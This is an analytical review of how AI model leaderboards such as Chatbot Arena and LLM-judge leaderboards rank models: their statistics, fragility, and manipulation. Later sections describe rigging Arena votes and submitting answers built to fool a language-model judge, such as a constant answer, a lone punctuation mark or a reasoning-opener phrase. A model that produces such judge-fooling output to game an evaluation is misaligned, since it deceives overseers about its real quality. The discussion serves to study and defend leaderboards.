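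That is a far larger saving than the 5% in Arena's simulation. The two savings aren't directly comparable, because one is in votes needed for precise scores and the other is in judgments needed for the right order, but the freedom to choose prompts probably explains some of the difference. How much active pairing helps also depends on how noisy the outcomes are. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), a simulation study, picking pairs by the uncertainty of their outcome recovered the ranking best when noise was low to moderate. Today's leading models win 50% to 54% of the time against each other, so the outcomes of their battles are about as noisy as possible.

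### What carries over

Active pairing needs only a record of which models were compared and which won, so it works with both human votes and judges' verdicts. A judge leaderboard can also stop early and choose its prompts. Arena can't choose its users' prompts, and it has to keep those users interested.

On either kind of leaderboard, active pairing reduces only random error, and it may make some biases worse. It selects more battles between closely matched models, where position bias is probably strongest, so an operator who uses it has more reason to randomise the order of the answers.

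Anchors would transfer badly to an arena, because every visitor would see the same middling model in every battle, and regular users would soon recognise it.

#### Live prompts

LMArena defends live prompts by arguing that models may have trained on any fixed test, and that new questions from real people show what users currently want. With a fixed set, every model answers the same questions, and stored answers allow retired models to be compared with new ones indefinitely. In the example of Old and New, a judge that compared both with Link on one fixed set would rate them equal. But a set fixed in the first year would still be 80% essay prompts after most users had moved on to code.

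An operator might replace the prompts to counter training on the test, but this brings back the retirement problem. Models that their makers have withdrawn can't answer the new prompts, so they keep their scores from the old ones.

A fixed set of prompts can't include some of what live users contribute. A person who asks for help with a letter knows who will read it and what it is meant to achieve, while a judge has only the prompt. In a longer conversation, the user's next message depends on the answers they have just read, so a stored second message may make no sense after a new model's first answer. The operator has to leave such conversations out, as Arena-Hard did, or have another language model play the user.

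## Whether one score per model is enough

If model A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, Bradley–Terry scores imply that A beats C in 69%, even if A and C have never met. Leaderboards need a rule like this because they can't compare every pair thoroughly. Arena's 427 models, for example, form about 91,000 pairs. The rule can fail when preferences run in a cycle, when voters separate nearly identical models more sharply than the models' scores imply, or when groups of voters want different things.

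Suppose a third of prompts ask for essays, a third for code and a third for advice. From best to worst, voters rank the models A, B, C on essays, B, C, A on code, and C, A, B on advice. The combined votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 67% of battles, although no voter has been inconsistent. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's own cyclic choices may also come from a mix of several consistent orderings.

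**Near-copies.** Suppose B is a new version of C. Against A, B wins 60% of battles and C wins 50%, so with one score per model, B should beat C 60% of the time. But B and C write almost the same answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. If B is usually better on those details, it might win 64% of its battles against C.

Suppose 60% of voters rank the models A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B in 60% of battles, and B beats C in 60%. Bradley-Terry scores based on those two results would predict that A beats C in 69% of battles, but the actual figure is 60%. Five equal groups with the orders ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB would produce the same pairwise results. If everyone tried only the top two models, A and B, 40% of the first population would miss their favourite, compared with 20% of the second.

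*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example with six models and two populations. In one population the top three include everyone's favourite, and in the other they are the three models that 40% of people like least. The paper also simulates 20 groups of users, one for each large category of prompts in Arena's 2025 data. When tastes within each group were similar, more than a fifth of users preferred some model outside the top five to all five. This didn't happen when tastes within groups varied widely. The groups came from prompt categories, so the simulation doesn't show that real voters are split this way. The paper proposes a ranking rule that protects large groups, but the rule needs a series of carefully chosen comparisons from each user, and most Arena visitors vote too rarely for that.

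### How voters judge near-copies

The best evidence on near-copies comes from 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, labelled every pair of models by how closely the two were related, using public information rather than votes. They then added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = k · (a − b)

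For unrelated models k is 1. A larger k means that votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores imply.

| Relation | Pairs (2024) | k, 2024 votes | k, 2025 votes | k, 2024 votes, ties as half wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 | 1.06 |

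A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% win rate to 57%, and 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. On Arena's scale, a 64.7% win rate is a lead of 105 points, and 60.3% is a lead of 73.

The 2025 figures come from 135,634 votes on newer models. Taken together, the multipliers are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but there are too few votes to establish each one separately.

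The effect does not appear to come from timing, which was a possible cause because Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor soon after launch. The multipliers barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Adjusting for the mix of prompts also made almost no difference.

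The treatment of ties matters more. The main analysis drops them, but voters declared a tie in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When versions don't tie, their results are more one-sided. If a tie counts as half a win, as it usually does on leaderboards, these two effects partly cancel, and the excess over 1 shrinks by half or more.

Similar wording may explain much of the effect. In the 2025 votes, model pairs whose answers were one standard deviation more alike in wording had a multiplier about 12% higher. After accounting for wording, family relationships between models added almost nothing in the 2025 votes but still mattered in the 2024 votes.

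### The nested-logit correction

The nested logit, a long-standing model in economics, puts similar options into a group, or nest, and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. The more alike the options are, the smaller λ is. For a choice between two options in the same nest, the model multiplies the difference in their scores by 1/λ, so a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a λ of 0.73.

Bakshi and colleagues grouped model versions into generations and generations into labs. Their full correction adds six parameters, three multipliers for wins and three for ties. On votes held back from the fit, the log-odds that plain scores predicted between related models were about 9% too close to even. The win multipliers reduced this to about 4%. But across all votes, the full correction cut prediction error by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that came from predicting ties better.

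The multipliers worked less well on later data. When the researchers fitted them to the 2024 votes and applied them to the 2025 votes, the predicted odds between related models became too lopsided, and any improvement in predicting the winner was too small to confirm. An operator would have to refit the multipliers regularly.

On the 2024 votes, the corrected and plain leaderboards had a rank correlation of 0.9999. The average model moved by 2 points, none moved by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. A multiplier can stretch a lead but can't reverse it, and about 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores. (A different correction, based on the similarity of answers, moved some models by up to 21 points on the 2025 votes. That would matter in a top ten that spans 26.)

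Departures from Bradley–Terry much larger than those Bakshi and colleagues found among Arena's related models could change the order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. With 100 battles per pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first even though A beats it. If C were an older version of B, B's developer could have lifted B past A just by keeping C on the leaderboard.

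### Choosing among three answers

Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample is commuters choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding a blue bus should draw commuters mainly from the red bus, which raises the odds of choosing the car over the red bus.

Arena's votes can't test this because voters see only two answers. Bakshi and colleagues instead asked four inexpensive judges to choose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts, collecting 138,400 judgments. They measured how often a judge chose an outsider over a given model, both when the third answer came from that model's sibling and when it came from an unrelated model of similar strength.

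The sibling raised the outsider's log-odds by 0.10 on average (0.05 to 0.16), and the estimate was positive for all four judges. A shift of that size would turn an even split between the outsider and the original model into 52.5% to 47.5%. But when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). The within-prompt shift was 0.12 for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, and slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5.

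Pooling prompts can create the effect even if a judge obeys Luce's axiom on every prompt. Suppose a judge picks each answer with probability proportional to its strength. On code prompts, model A has strength 4 and outsider T has strength 1, and on essays the numbers are reversed. If the third answer always has strength 2.5, each model wins a third of the choices overall. If the third answer instead comes from a sibling with the same strengths as A, T wins 39% and A wins 31%, because the sibling wins mostly on code prompts, where A is also strong. Siblings in the experiment tended to do well on the same prompts, so this probably accounts for part of the pooled result.

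(People choosing among up to four answers in PRISM, an older set of human ratings, showed a clear red-bus effect only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1.)

For a judge leaderboard, the choices between two answers matter more. For versions of one model, the fitted multiplier was 1.49 with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge, 1.33 with GPT-4.1 nano, 1.18 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.15 with DeepSeek V3.2, though the interval for DeepSeek V3.2 includes 1. These results resemble the human result, but they rest on only two pairs of versions. For sizes, the multipliers ranged from 0.91 to 1.52. So the same correction can be fitted to judges' verdicts, but it has to be fitted separately for each judge.

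### Cycles in votes and verdicts

Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The method splits the pairwise log-odds into a part that single scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder was 4.2% of the total (measured in squared log-odds), while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). So the votes do depart from Bradley–Terry, but only slightly.

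*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that results can have a cyclic component and still produce a consistent order, so the remainder doesn't mean that voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Near-copies with inflated win rates also add to the remainder, and so does pooling different prompts and voters. Xing proposes limited attention as a cause, since voters may miss differences that are hard to see. But that would make votes between near-copies less decisive, and Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite.

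#### How often judges contradict themselves

With a judge, researchers can look for cycles on a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with two judges that are now old, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Each judge compared three models' answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. These are the shares of prompts on which the three verdicts fit no ranking, across four sets of three models:

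| Judge | Near-even verdicts count as ties | Every verdict counts as a win or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.4% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.2% to 2.0% |

The higher figures include cases such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C, which may reflect only small differences that add up. The right-hand column counts only true cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a true cycle 25% of the time, so they were rare even for GPT-3.5-Turbo. That doesn't make it a good judge, since a judge that always picks the longest answer would never produce a cycle.

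Nearly all the contradictions came from prompts on which the judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers. For the three most evenly matched models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both orders on 217 prompts, and one of those (0.5%) was non-transitive. Of the other 588 prompts, 67 (11%) were non-transitive. Position bias is probably the main cause, though a judge with no clear preference between two answers would produce the same pattern. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before judging made it more consistent between orders but raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 68 to 153.

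Newer judges don't necessarily produce fewer cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes intransitivity as common in the literature and worse for weaker judges.

#### What a round-robin repairs

Contradictions on single prompts mostly disappear when results are averaged across prompts. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of 20 models. When it judged each pair of answers in both orders, the overall win rates contained no cycle. When it judged each pair in one randomly chosen order, there was one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

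There were also smaller departures from the single-score predictions. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. If the three win rates are treated as independent samples, the discrepancy is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance.

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. Like all Bradley–Terry scores, the results can't represent a cycle, but the ranking no longer depends on a single anchor. Without length control, AlpacaEval's ranking put about 35 of the 190 pairs of models in the opposite order from Arena's, and the round-robin reduced this to 30. With length control, the round-robin reduced it from 17 to 13. Length control therefore helped much more than the round-robin,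 and some of the round-robin's gain may come from having many more verdicts.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version that matches each new model with opponents close to its current score. Adding a twentieth model then takes 5 matches instead of 19, and the correlation with Arena is almost the same.

### Separate scores for each prompt

A model's average score may be a poor guide for someone who only writes database queries in SQL. A separate leaderboard for each topic could help, but rare topics get few votes. SQL queries make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total.

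*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a language model to read a prompt and predict every model's Bradley–Terry score on it. The training data included up to 1.5 million Arena votes. In predicting new votes, it improved on a leaderboard with one score per model by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on guessing. In January 2025, a system that used these scores to send each prompt to a suitable model came first on Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader.

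That is strong evidence that one score per model leaves out useful information. Giving each type of prompt its own ranking would also deal with a cycle like the one among essays, code and advice, but it doesn't necessarily help with near-copies. When Bakshi and colleagues gave models separate scores for 20 topics, the multipliers in the 2025 votes rose slightly instead of disappearing. Separate rankings also don't help when two people with the same prompt want different answers.

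The method would also work on a judge's verdicts, but the operator of a judge leaderboard needs it less. The operator can collect a few hundred SQL prompts and run the judge on them instead of waiting for users to ask about SQL. At Arena-Hard's prices, 5,000 verdicts would cost about $100.

### Rankings that ignore duplicates

When the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right, the number of near-copies of a model on a leaderboard can affect other models' ranks. In Xing's example, a duplicate of C would give B another 88 wins but A only another 60, widening B's lead over A.

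Much of the research on this concerns reward models, which score answers during training. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues that protecting against exact duplicates is not enough, because two generated answers are rarely identical. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted Bradley–Terry fit that stays stable when near-duplicates are added. A leaderboard could similarly give less weight to comparisons against models that are near-copies of each other. Someone would have to decide which models count as copies, and companies would have a stake in that decision.

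*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability so that no model would beat a random draw from the lottery more than half the time. In Xing's example, A gets all the probability because it beats both others, and in the cycle each model gets a third. The paper's version is designed to be robust across groups of users, and adding weaker copies of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities. But it mainly identifies the best model or models, and it could give most models on a long leaderboard a probability of zero. It also relies on the result for each pair of models, and Arena's nine million votes would provide only about 100 per pair even if they were spread evenly.

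Duplicate prompts cause a related problem. In a simulation in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), developers who tried to raise their Elo ratings specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most often. Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks prompts that separate the models and two others pick models. Each model's rating depends on how it performs when all three play well, so adding copies of a prompt or a model doesn't change the ratings.

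This method suits a judge leaderboard better than Arena, because it requires a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt, and Arena usually gets only one vote per prompt. But the resulting ratings no longer describe how often users would prefer a model. For example, if half of all users ask for help with emails, those prompts may be redundant for telling models apart even though they are half of what people want.

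### Comparing a new version with its predecessor

The misfit is a minor problem for most readers of a leaderboard. It has little effect on the overall order, and on Arena the odds between unrelated models follow the Bradley–Terry rule closely on average. The odds between related models are less reliable, which matters most when a company says how much better its new version is than the old one.

Even there the error is usually small. If a new version leads the old one by 30 points, plain scores imply that it wins 54.3% of battles. With a multiplier of 1.37 it would win 55.9%, or 55.1% with the 1.19 that applies when ties count as half wins. The plain scores still favor the right model but understate its advantage. More votes against other models won't fix this. The sandwich intervals that Chiang and colleagues chose don't account for it either, because they measure uncertainty in the best-fitting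 scores, and even those scores can give the wrong odds for a particular pair.

The simplest remedy is to compare the two versions directly. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, Bakshi and colleagues found that 300 decisive votes between two related models were enough to estimate their win rate with a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. The same accuracy took about 3,000 votes when the models faced unrelated opponents instead. Arena already has many direct votes between related models and could publish the results beside the scores.

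The remedy is even more useful on a judge leaderboard with an anchor, where the judge never compares the two versions directly and their odds are always inferred. If the operator has kept both versions' answers to 500 prompts, having the judge compare them in both orders would cost about $20.

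## How few votes can change a ranking

A model can lose first place because different people happened to vote, because its lead depended on a handful of votes, or because someone cheated. Confidence intervals account only for who happened to vote. To find out how much a ranking depends on a few votes, an analyst can delete the most influential ones and refit the scores. This doesn't measure how hard it is to cheat, because a cheater can't delete other people's votes and has to add new ones without getting caught.

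### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes the leader. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each vote separately. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, deleting one battle changes a model's score by roughly

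(p − y) / (n · v)

Here y is 1 if the ranked model won the battle and 0 if it lost, p is its win probability under the Bradley–Terry model, n is the number of battles it fought, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over those battles. Deleting an upset therefore changes the score most. For a model with 2,000 battles and a v of 0.2, deleting a loss to an equal opponent raises its score by about 0.2 points on Arena's scale, and deleting a loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning raises it by 0.4.

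The method deletes the votes with the largest estimated effects, then refits the scores to check that the leader has changed. It can miss a smaller set of votes whose deletion would also change the leader, so its counts are upper limits on the number of deletions needed.

| Data | Evaluator | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
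| Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |

The human ranking was more fragile than the judge's on Arena's data but less fragile on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of evaluator is systematically more sensitive, so replacing voters with a judge would not by itself make rankings less fragile.

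The two Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-0125 to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Deleting these votes moved GPT-4-0125 ahead of GPT-4-1106. (The paper sometimes names GPT-4-0125 as the original leader, but deleting a model's losses raises its score, so it must originally have been second.) One user had asked how to package Python classes, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-5.1 rated the losing answer as clearly better in both cases.

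Both votes may well have been mistakes, but the method picks out upsets, so it would find votes like these in any large set. An operator who deleted them would also have to delete the mistakes that helped GPT-4-0125, or the correction would favour that model.

### The near tie at the top

One objection is that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of Arena's votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials, and when they deleted 0.1%, it changed in 3 of 100. Deleting 1% of the data at random typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error, so these results imply that the lead was 6% or 7% of its standard error. A fresh sample of the same size would have put the other version first almost half the time. The confidence intervals already showed that the order was uncertain.

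The leader also changed with the way ties were counted. An earlier version of the paper left ties out, and GPT-4-0125 led until the researchers deleted nine votes. The later version counts a tie as half a win for each model, and GPT-4-1106 leads.

The leader was harder to displace when its lead was larger. After Huang and colleagues removed the runner-up and all its battles, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader, and after they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63. That is only 0.1% of all votes, but most votes have little effect on who leads. Every influential vote they found came from a battle involving at least one of the two models that swapped places. The 64 models averaged about 1,800 battles each, and 63 is 3.5% of that.

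A ranking isn't necessarily unreliable just because deleting a tiny percentage of votes would change it. With more votes, smaller leads become statistically significant, and erasing them takes a smaller share of the votes. If two models have 2,000 battles each and the same v of 0.2, a lead of 24 points is just large enough to be significant, and deleting about 60 upsets, or 3% of one model's battles, would erase it. With 200,000 battles each, a lead of 2.4 points is significant, and deleting 0.3% would erase it.

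Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert evaluators and carefully written prompts. That may help, but MT-Bench also compares only a few models, with larger gaps between them. In an earlier analysis without ties, the experts preferred its top model to the runner-up in 63% of battles between the two, compared with 55% for the top two on Arena. The same method changed the top team in a ranking of 50 basketball teams by deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games. Basketball has no careless voters or vague prompts, so a narrow lead is enough to make a ranking fragile.

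### Adding and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing results. These are the smallest numbers of changes they found that put a different competitor first, with a limit of 5% of the data:

| Data | Delete | Reverse | Add, choosing the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
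| Arena, voters | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, language model | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 92 | 46 | none found |
| WebDev Arena, voters | 179 | 12 | none found |
| NBA games | 24 | 15 | 55 |

Reversing a vote has the largest effect because it removes a result and adds the opposite one. On Arena's data, adding nine battles also changed the leader, even though the higher-scoring model won all of them. When the top scores are that close, an operator could change the leader just by choosing which pairs to compare.

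#### Why the two studies' counts differ

The two studies report the same numbers of deletions for the judge's verdicts on Arena's data (9) and for MT-Bench's experts (92). Their numbers differ for Arena's voters (2 versus 5), the NBA games (17 versus 24) and WebDev Arena, which ranks models on building websites (18 versus 179).

Neither paper explains the differences. Ties don't account for them, because the two papers' rules for ties are equivalent and the counts also differ for basketball, which has no ties. For Arena's voters, a less thorough search probably isn't the whole explanation either. Reversing a vote moves the scores further than deleting it, so if two deletions are enough, reversing the same two votes should be too. Yet Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three reversals. Their fit probably started with a slightly larger gap between the top two models, perhaps because they prepared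 the data or fitted the scores differently.

For WebDev Arena, their search probably missed a smaller set of deletions. In the other six datasets they studied, they needed at most twice as many deletions as reversals, but here they needed 179 deletions and 12 reversals. The 18 deletions that Huang and colleagues found are 1.5 times the number of reversals, which is in line with the other datasets.

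Both teams confirmed their results by refitting the scores, so each count is valid for the fit that produced it. But the difference between two and five votes means little, because such small details of the analysis can cause it.

#### Requiring a clear lead

A stricter test counts a reversal only if the model that moves up ends with a confidence interval entirely above that of the model it passes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 13 times as many vote changes on average to meet this standard as to swap two models' ranks. On Arena's data, deleting 2 votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and deleting 19 gave the model originally in 23rd a clear lead. For each dataset, the researchers chose the boundary between ranks where a clear reversal looked easiest, so the factor of 13 doesn't apply to first place.

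Huang and colleagues also repeated their analysis using confidence intervals and a criterion that was easier to meet. They treated all models not clearly below the best as tied for first, and counted any change in which models were in that group. Changing the group took deleting 29 of Arena's votes, compared with 75 of the judge's verdicts. Joining a tie for first doesn't show that a model is better than the others, so the 29 votes are weaker evidence of instability than the 19.

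#### Lower places and the order as a whole

The number of votes needed to change a ranking depends on the gap between models at that point, so first place isn't always the easiest to change. In Huang and colleagues' data, one vote was enough to swap 10th and 11th place on Arena, but changing which models made the top three took 29. A developer's advertised place in the top ten may therefore depend on a single vote.

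The order as a whole is much more stable. Reversing the 30 votes that affect it most still left a Kendall's tau of about 0.985 with the original order, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among 64 models swapped places. Reversing 30 votes at random changed almost nothing. A ranking that keeps more than 99% of its pairs in order after the worst 30 reversals seems fairly robust, although Oyarhoseini and colleagues call the leaderboards non-robust in this respect too.

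Removing whole models can also change a ranking. Deleting the most influential model on Arena, along with 6.2% of the votes, moved 28 others, one of them by ten places, and changed five places in the top ten. Removing a model from the judge's data moved 25 others. But on MT-Bench, removing a model and 30% of the votes did not change the ranking. The number of battles a model had fought was the best predictor of how much its removal affected the ranking.

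Oyarhoseini and colleagues compare this to retiring a model, but an operator can retire a model and keep its old battles. Deleting 6% of votes at random would also cause some of the movement in the ranking, because so many models have nearly equal scores.

### What rigging the votes would cost

A cheat has to find battles that include the model they want to promote. The names are hidden, but the cheat can often use software to identify which model wrote an answer. On a leaderboard with 190 models, each model appears in only about 1% of battles if all are equally likely to be picked, so most battles are no use to the cheat.

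This is why published estimates of how many votes are needed differ so much. In simulations reported in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), raising the last of 129 models by one place took 126 votes, and raising it by 50 places took 1,246. These figures count only votes in battles that include the model. If it appeared in 1% of battles, an attacker would have to go through about 12,600 battles to raise it one place and about 125,000 to raise it 50.

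Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a cheat can also raise a target model by voting in battles between other models. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so each of these votes can slightly change the target's position. They simulated this with about 1.7 million past Arena votes and did not test it on the live site. Adding 20,000 rigged votes raised the target models, most of them low-ranked, by about ten places, compared with four when the cheat voted only in battles that included the target. Even a model that never appeared in the new battles could rise by five or six places.

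The paper's main results come from 20,000 votes, or about 2,000 for each place gained, although it is best known for its claim that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank. Huang and colleagues go further than those results when they cite the paper as showing that a few hundred votes can change the top rankings.

#### The cost near the top today

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough cost for today's leaders. If a model with n votes is level with its opponents, raising its score by D points takes about

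n · (10^(D/400) − 1) / 2

extra wins. To gain 26 points, the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026, a model with 4,255 votes would need about 340 rigged wins, and one with 84,109 votes would need about 6,800. New models are therefore much cheaper to promote, although honest votes cast later would dilute the gain. At an appearance rate of 1%, a cheat would have to go through about 34,000 battles to cast 340 useful votes. Arena shows new models more often than that, which would lower the cost.

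#### Defences against rigging

Limiting how many votes each visitor can cast slows large-scale rigging, and requiring accounts makes each extra identity more expensive. Neither measure stops a cheat who can afford many accounts, and requiring a login may also drive away ordinary visitors.

Min and colleagues tested three ways to detect rigged votes. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from the crudest rigging method. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught more sophisticated rigging, but it mostly failed when the cheat also cast some ordinary votes. The third defence discarded new votes that contradicted the expected result. At its strictest setting, it reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

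That third defence would also damage honest data. At its strictest setting, it throws out every upset in a pair where the favourite has more than a 70% chance of winning. If a model really beats another 75% of the time, it would win every new battle that was kept. This would exaggerate the favourite's lead and make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

Adjusting for length doesn't stop rigging either. Min and colleagues still raised their target models by an average of four places on a length-controlled version of the leaderboard. The adjustment corrects for how length influences voters, but someone rigging the ranking votes for a particular model whatever its answers look like.

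### Careless voters

Some visitors vote without reading the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) that when 10% of votes are careless, models can move by up to five places.

If careless voters choose at random and appear equally often in every kind of battle, they shrink the gaps between models without favouring any model. Suppose one model leads another by 30 points and so wins 54.3% of their battles. If 10% of the votes become random, it wins 53.9% and its lead shrinks to 27 points. The order should stay the same on average, but neighbouring models can easily swap places by chance. Careless votes are a greater problem if they are concentrated on certain models, for instance because visitors stop reading when answers are long.

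A language-model judge that guesses on hard prompts affects the scores in the same way as careless human voters. In both cases, more data reduces the random error but doesn't restore the gaps between scores. An operator can find a judge's guesses by asking it the same question again, and may find careless voters by looking for votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read the answers.

### Answers that fool a judge

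Outsiders can't add votes to a judge leaderboard, but a developer can submit answers designed to win the judge's approval. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Its "model" gave every prompt the same answer, one that people would have rejected at once, and still achieved high win rates on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval.

Almost empty answers could also fool judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested how often judges accept such answers as correct. GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark up to 35% of the time. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accepted a short phrase that only introduces reasoning 60% to 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1 were vulnerable too. Models trained specifically to mark answers generally did better, and the paper's own model, trained to resist such tricks, did best.

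These rates don't translate directly into leaderboard wins, because the judges graded whether a single answer was correct. A judge that compares two answers would be given a real attempt alongside the punctuation mark. The constant answer is more worrying because it did win comparisons.

All these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about judges in use in late 2026. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' audit rarely missed a correct answer, but they were comparing ordinary attempts, not text written to mislead them. Leaderboard operators should therefore test their own judges with blank, irrelevant and repeated answers, and test again whenever a judge or its instructions change.

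### Why most defences don't carry over

The more places a cheat wants a model to gain in an arena, the more battles they have to rig, and preventing this requires the arena to control who votes. On a leaderboard scored by a language-model judge, an answer that fools the judge can win on every prompt in a single run, so the leaderboard has to control what the judge reads.

| Defence | Human-preference arena | Judge leaderboard |
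| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts and rate limits | Make each extra vote more expensive | Limit repeated attempts, but one entry can be enough |
| Checks for unusual voting | Catch crude rigging | Have no outside voters to check |
| Hidden prompts | Don't apply, because users write their own | Prevent memorising, but not a constant answer |
| Checks on answers | Remove answers that name the model | Catch blank, repeated or irrelevant answers |
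| Several evaluators | Are already present | Help if the judges have different weaknesses |

Hiding the prompts doesn't stop a developer from cheating with a constant answer, which doesn't require knowing the question. A check for identical answers would catch this, but a developer could vary the wording. Adding judges helps only if the same text doesn't work on all of them, and the near-empty answers worked on models from several companies. Reading a small random sample of each entrant's answers would take little effort and expose the crudest cheating.

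Checks on answers transfer only partly. Arena's filter for model names makes it harder for someone rigging votes to identify the battles that involve a particular model. But a developer could give its model a recognisable style that contains no name and that no filter would flag. That style would have no effect on a judge leaderboard unless the judge happened to score it higher.

The method for finding influential results works on both kinds of leaderboard, but an operator can do more with it when the evaluator is a language model. If nine verdicts decide first place, the operator can rerun the judge on those prompts, swap the order of the answers, or have a person check the verdicts. The operator should also recheck a random sample, because correcting only the verdicts that hurt one model would favour that model. An arena can't go back to the people who cast the two decisive Arena votes,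 so the best it can do is collect more votes on the two leading models or report that they are tied.

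## Panels of judges and correction with human labels

Arena's scores combine the preferences of many thousands of people, while most judge leaderboards rely on a single language model. An operator can narrow that difference by having several models judge every battle, or by collecting some human votes and using them to correct the judge's verdicts. Both approaches can help, but usually less than the number of judges or verdicts suggests.

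### Independent and shared errors

Suppose five judges each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

With 25 such judges it would be about 98%. Some verdicts will almost certainly be wrong, but a majority of the judges is unlikely to be wrong on the same battle.

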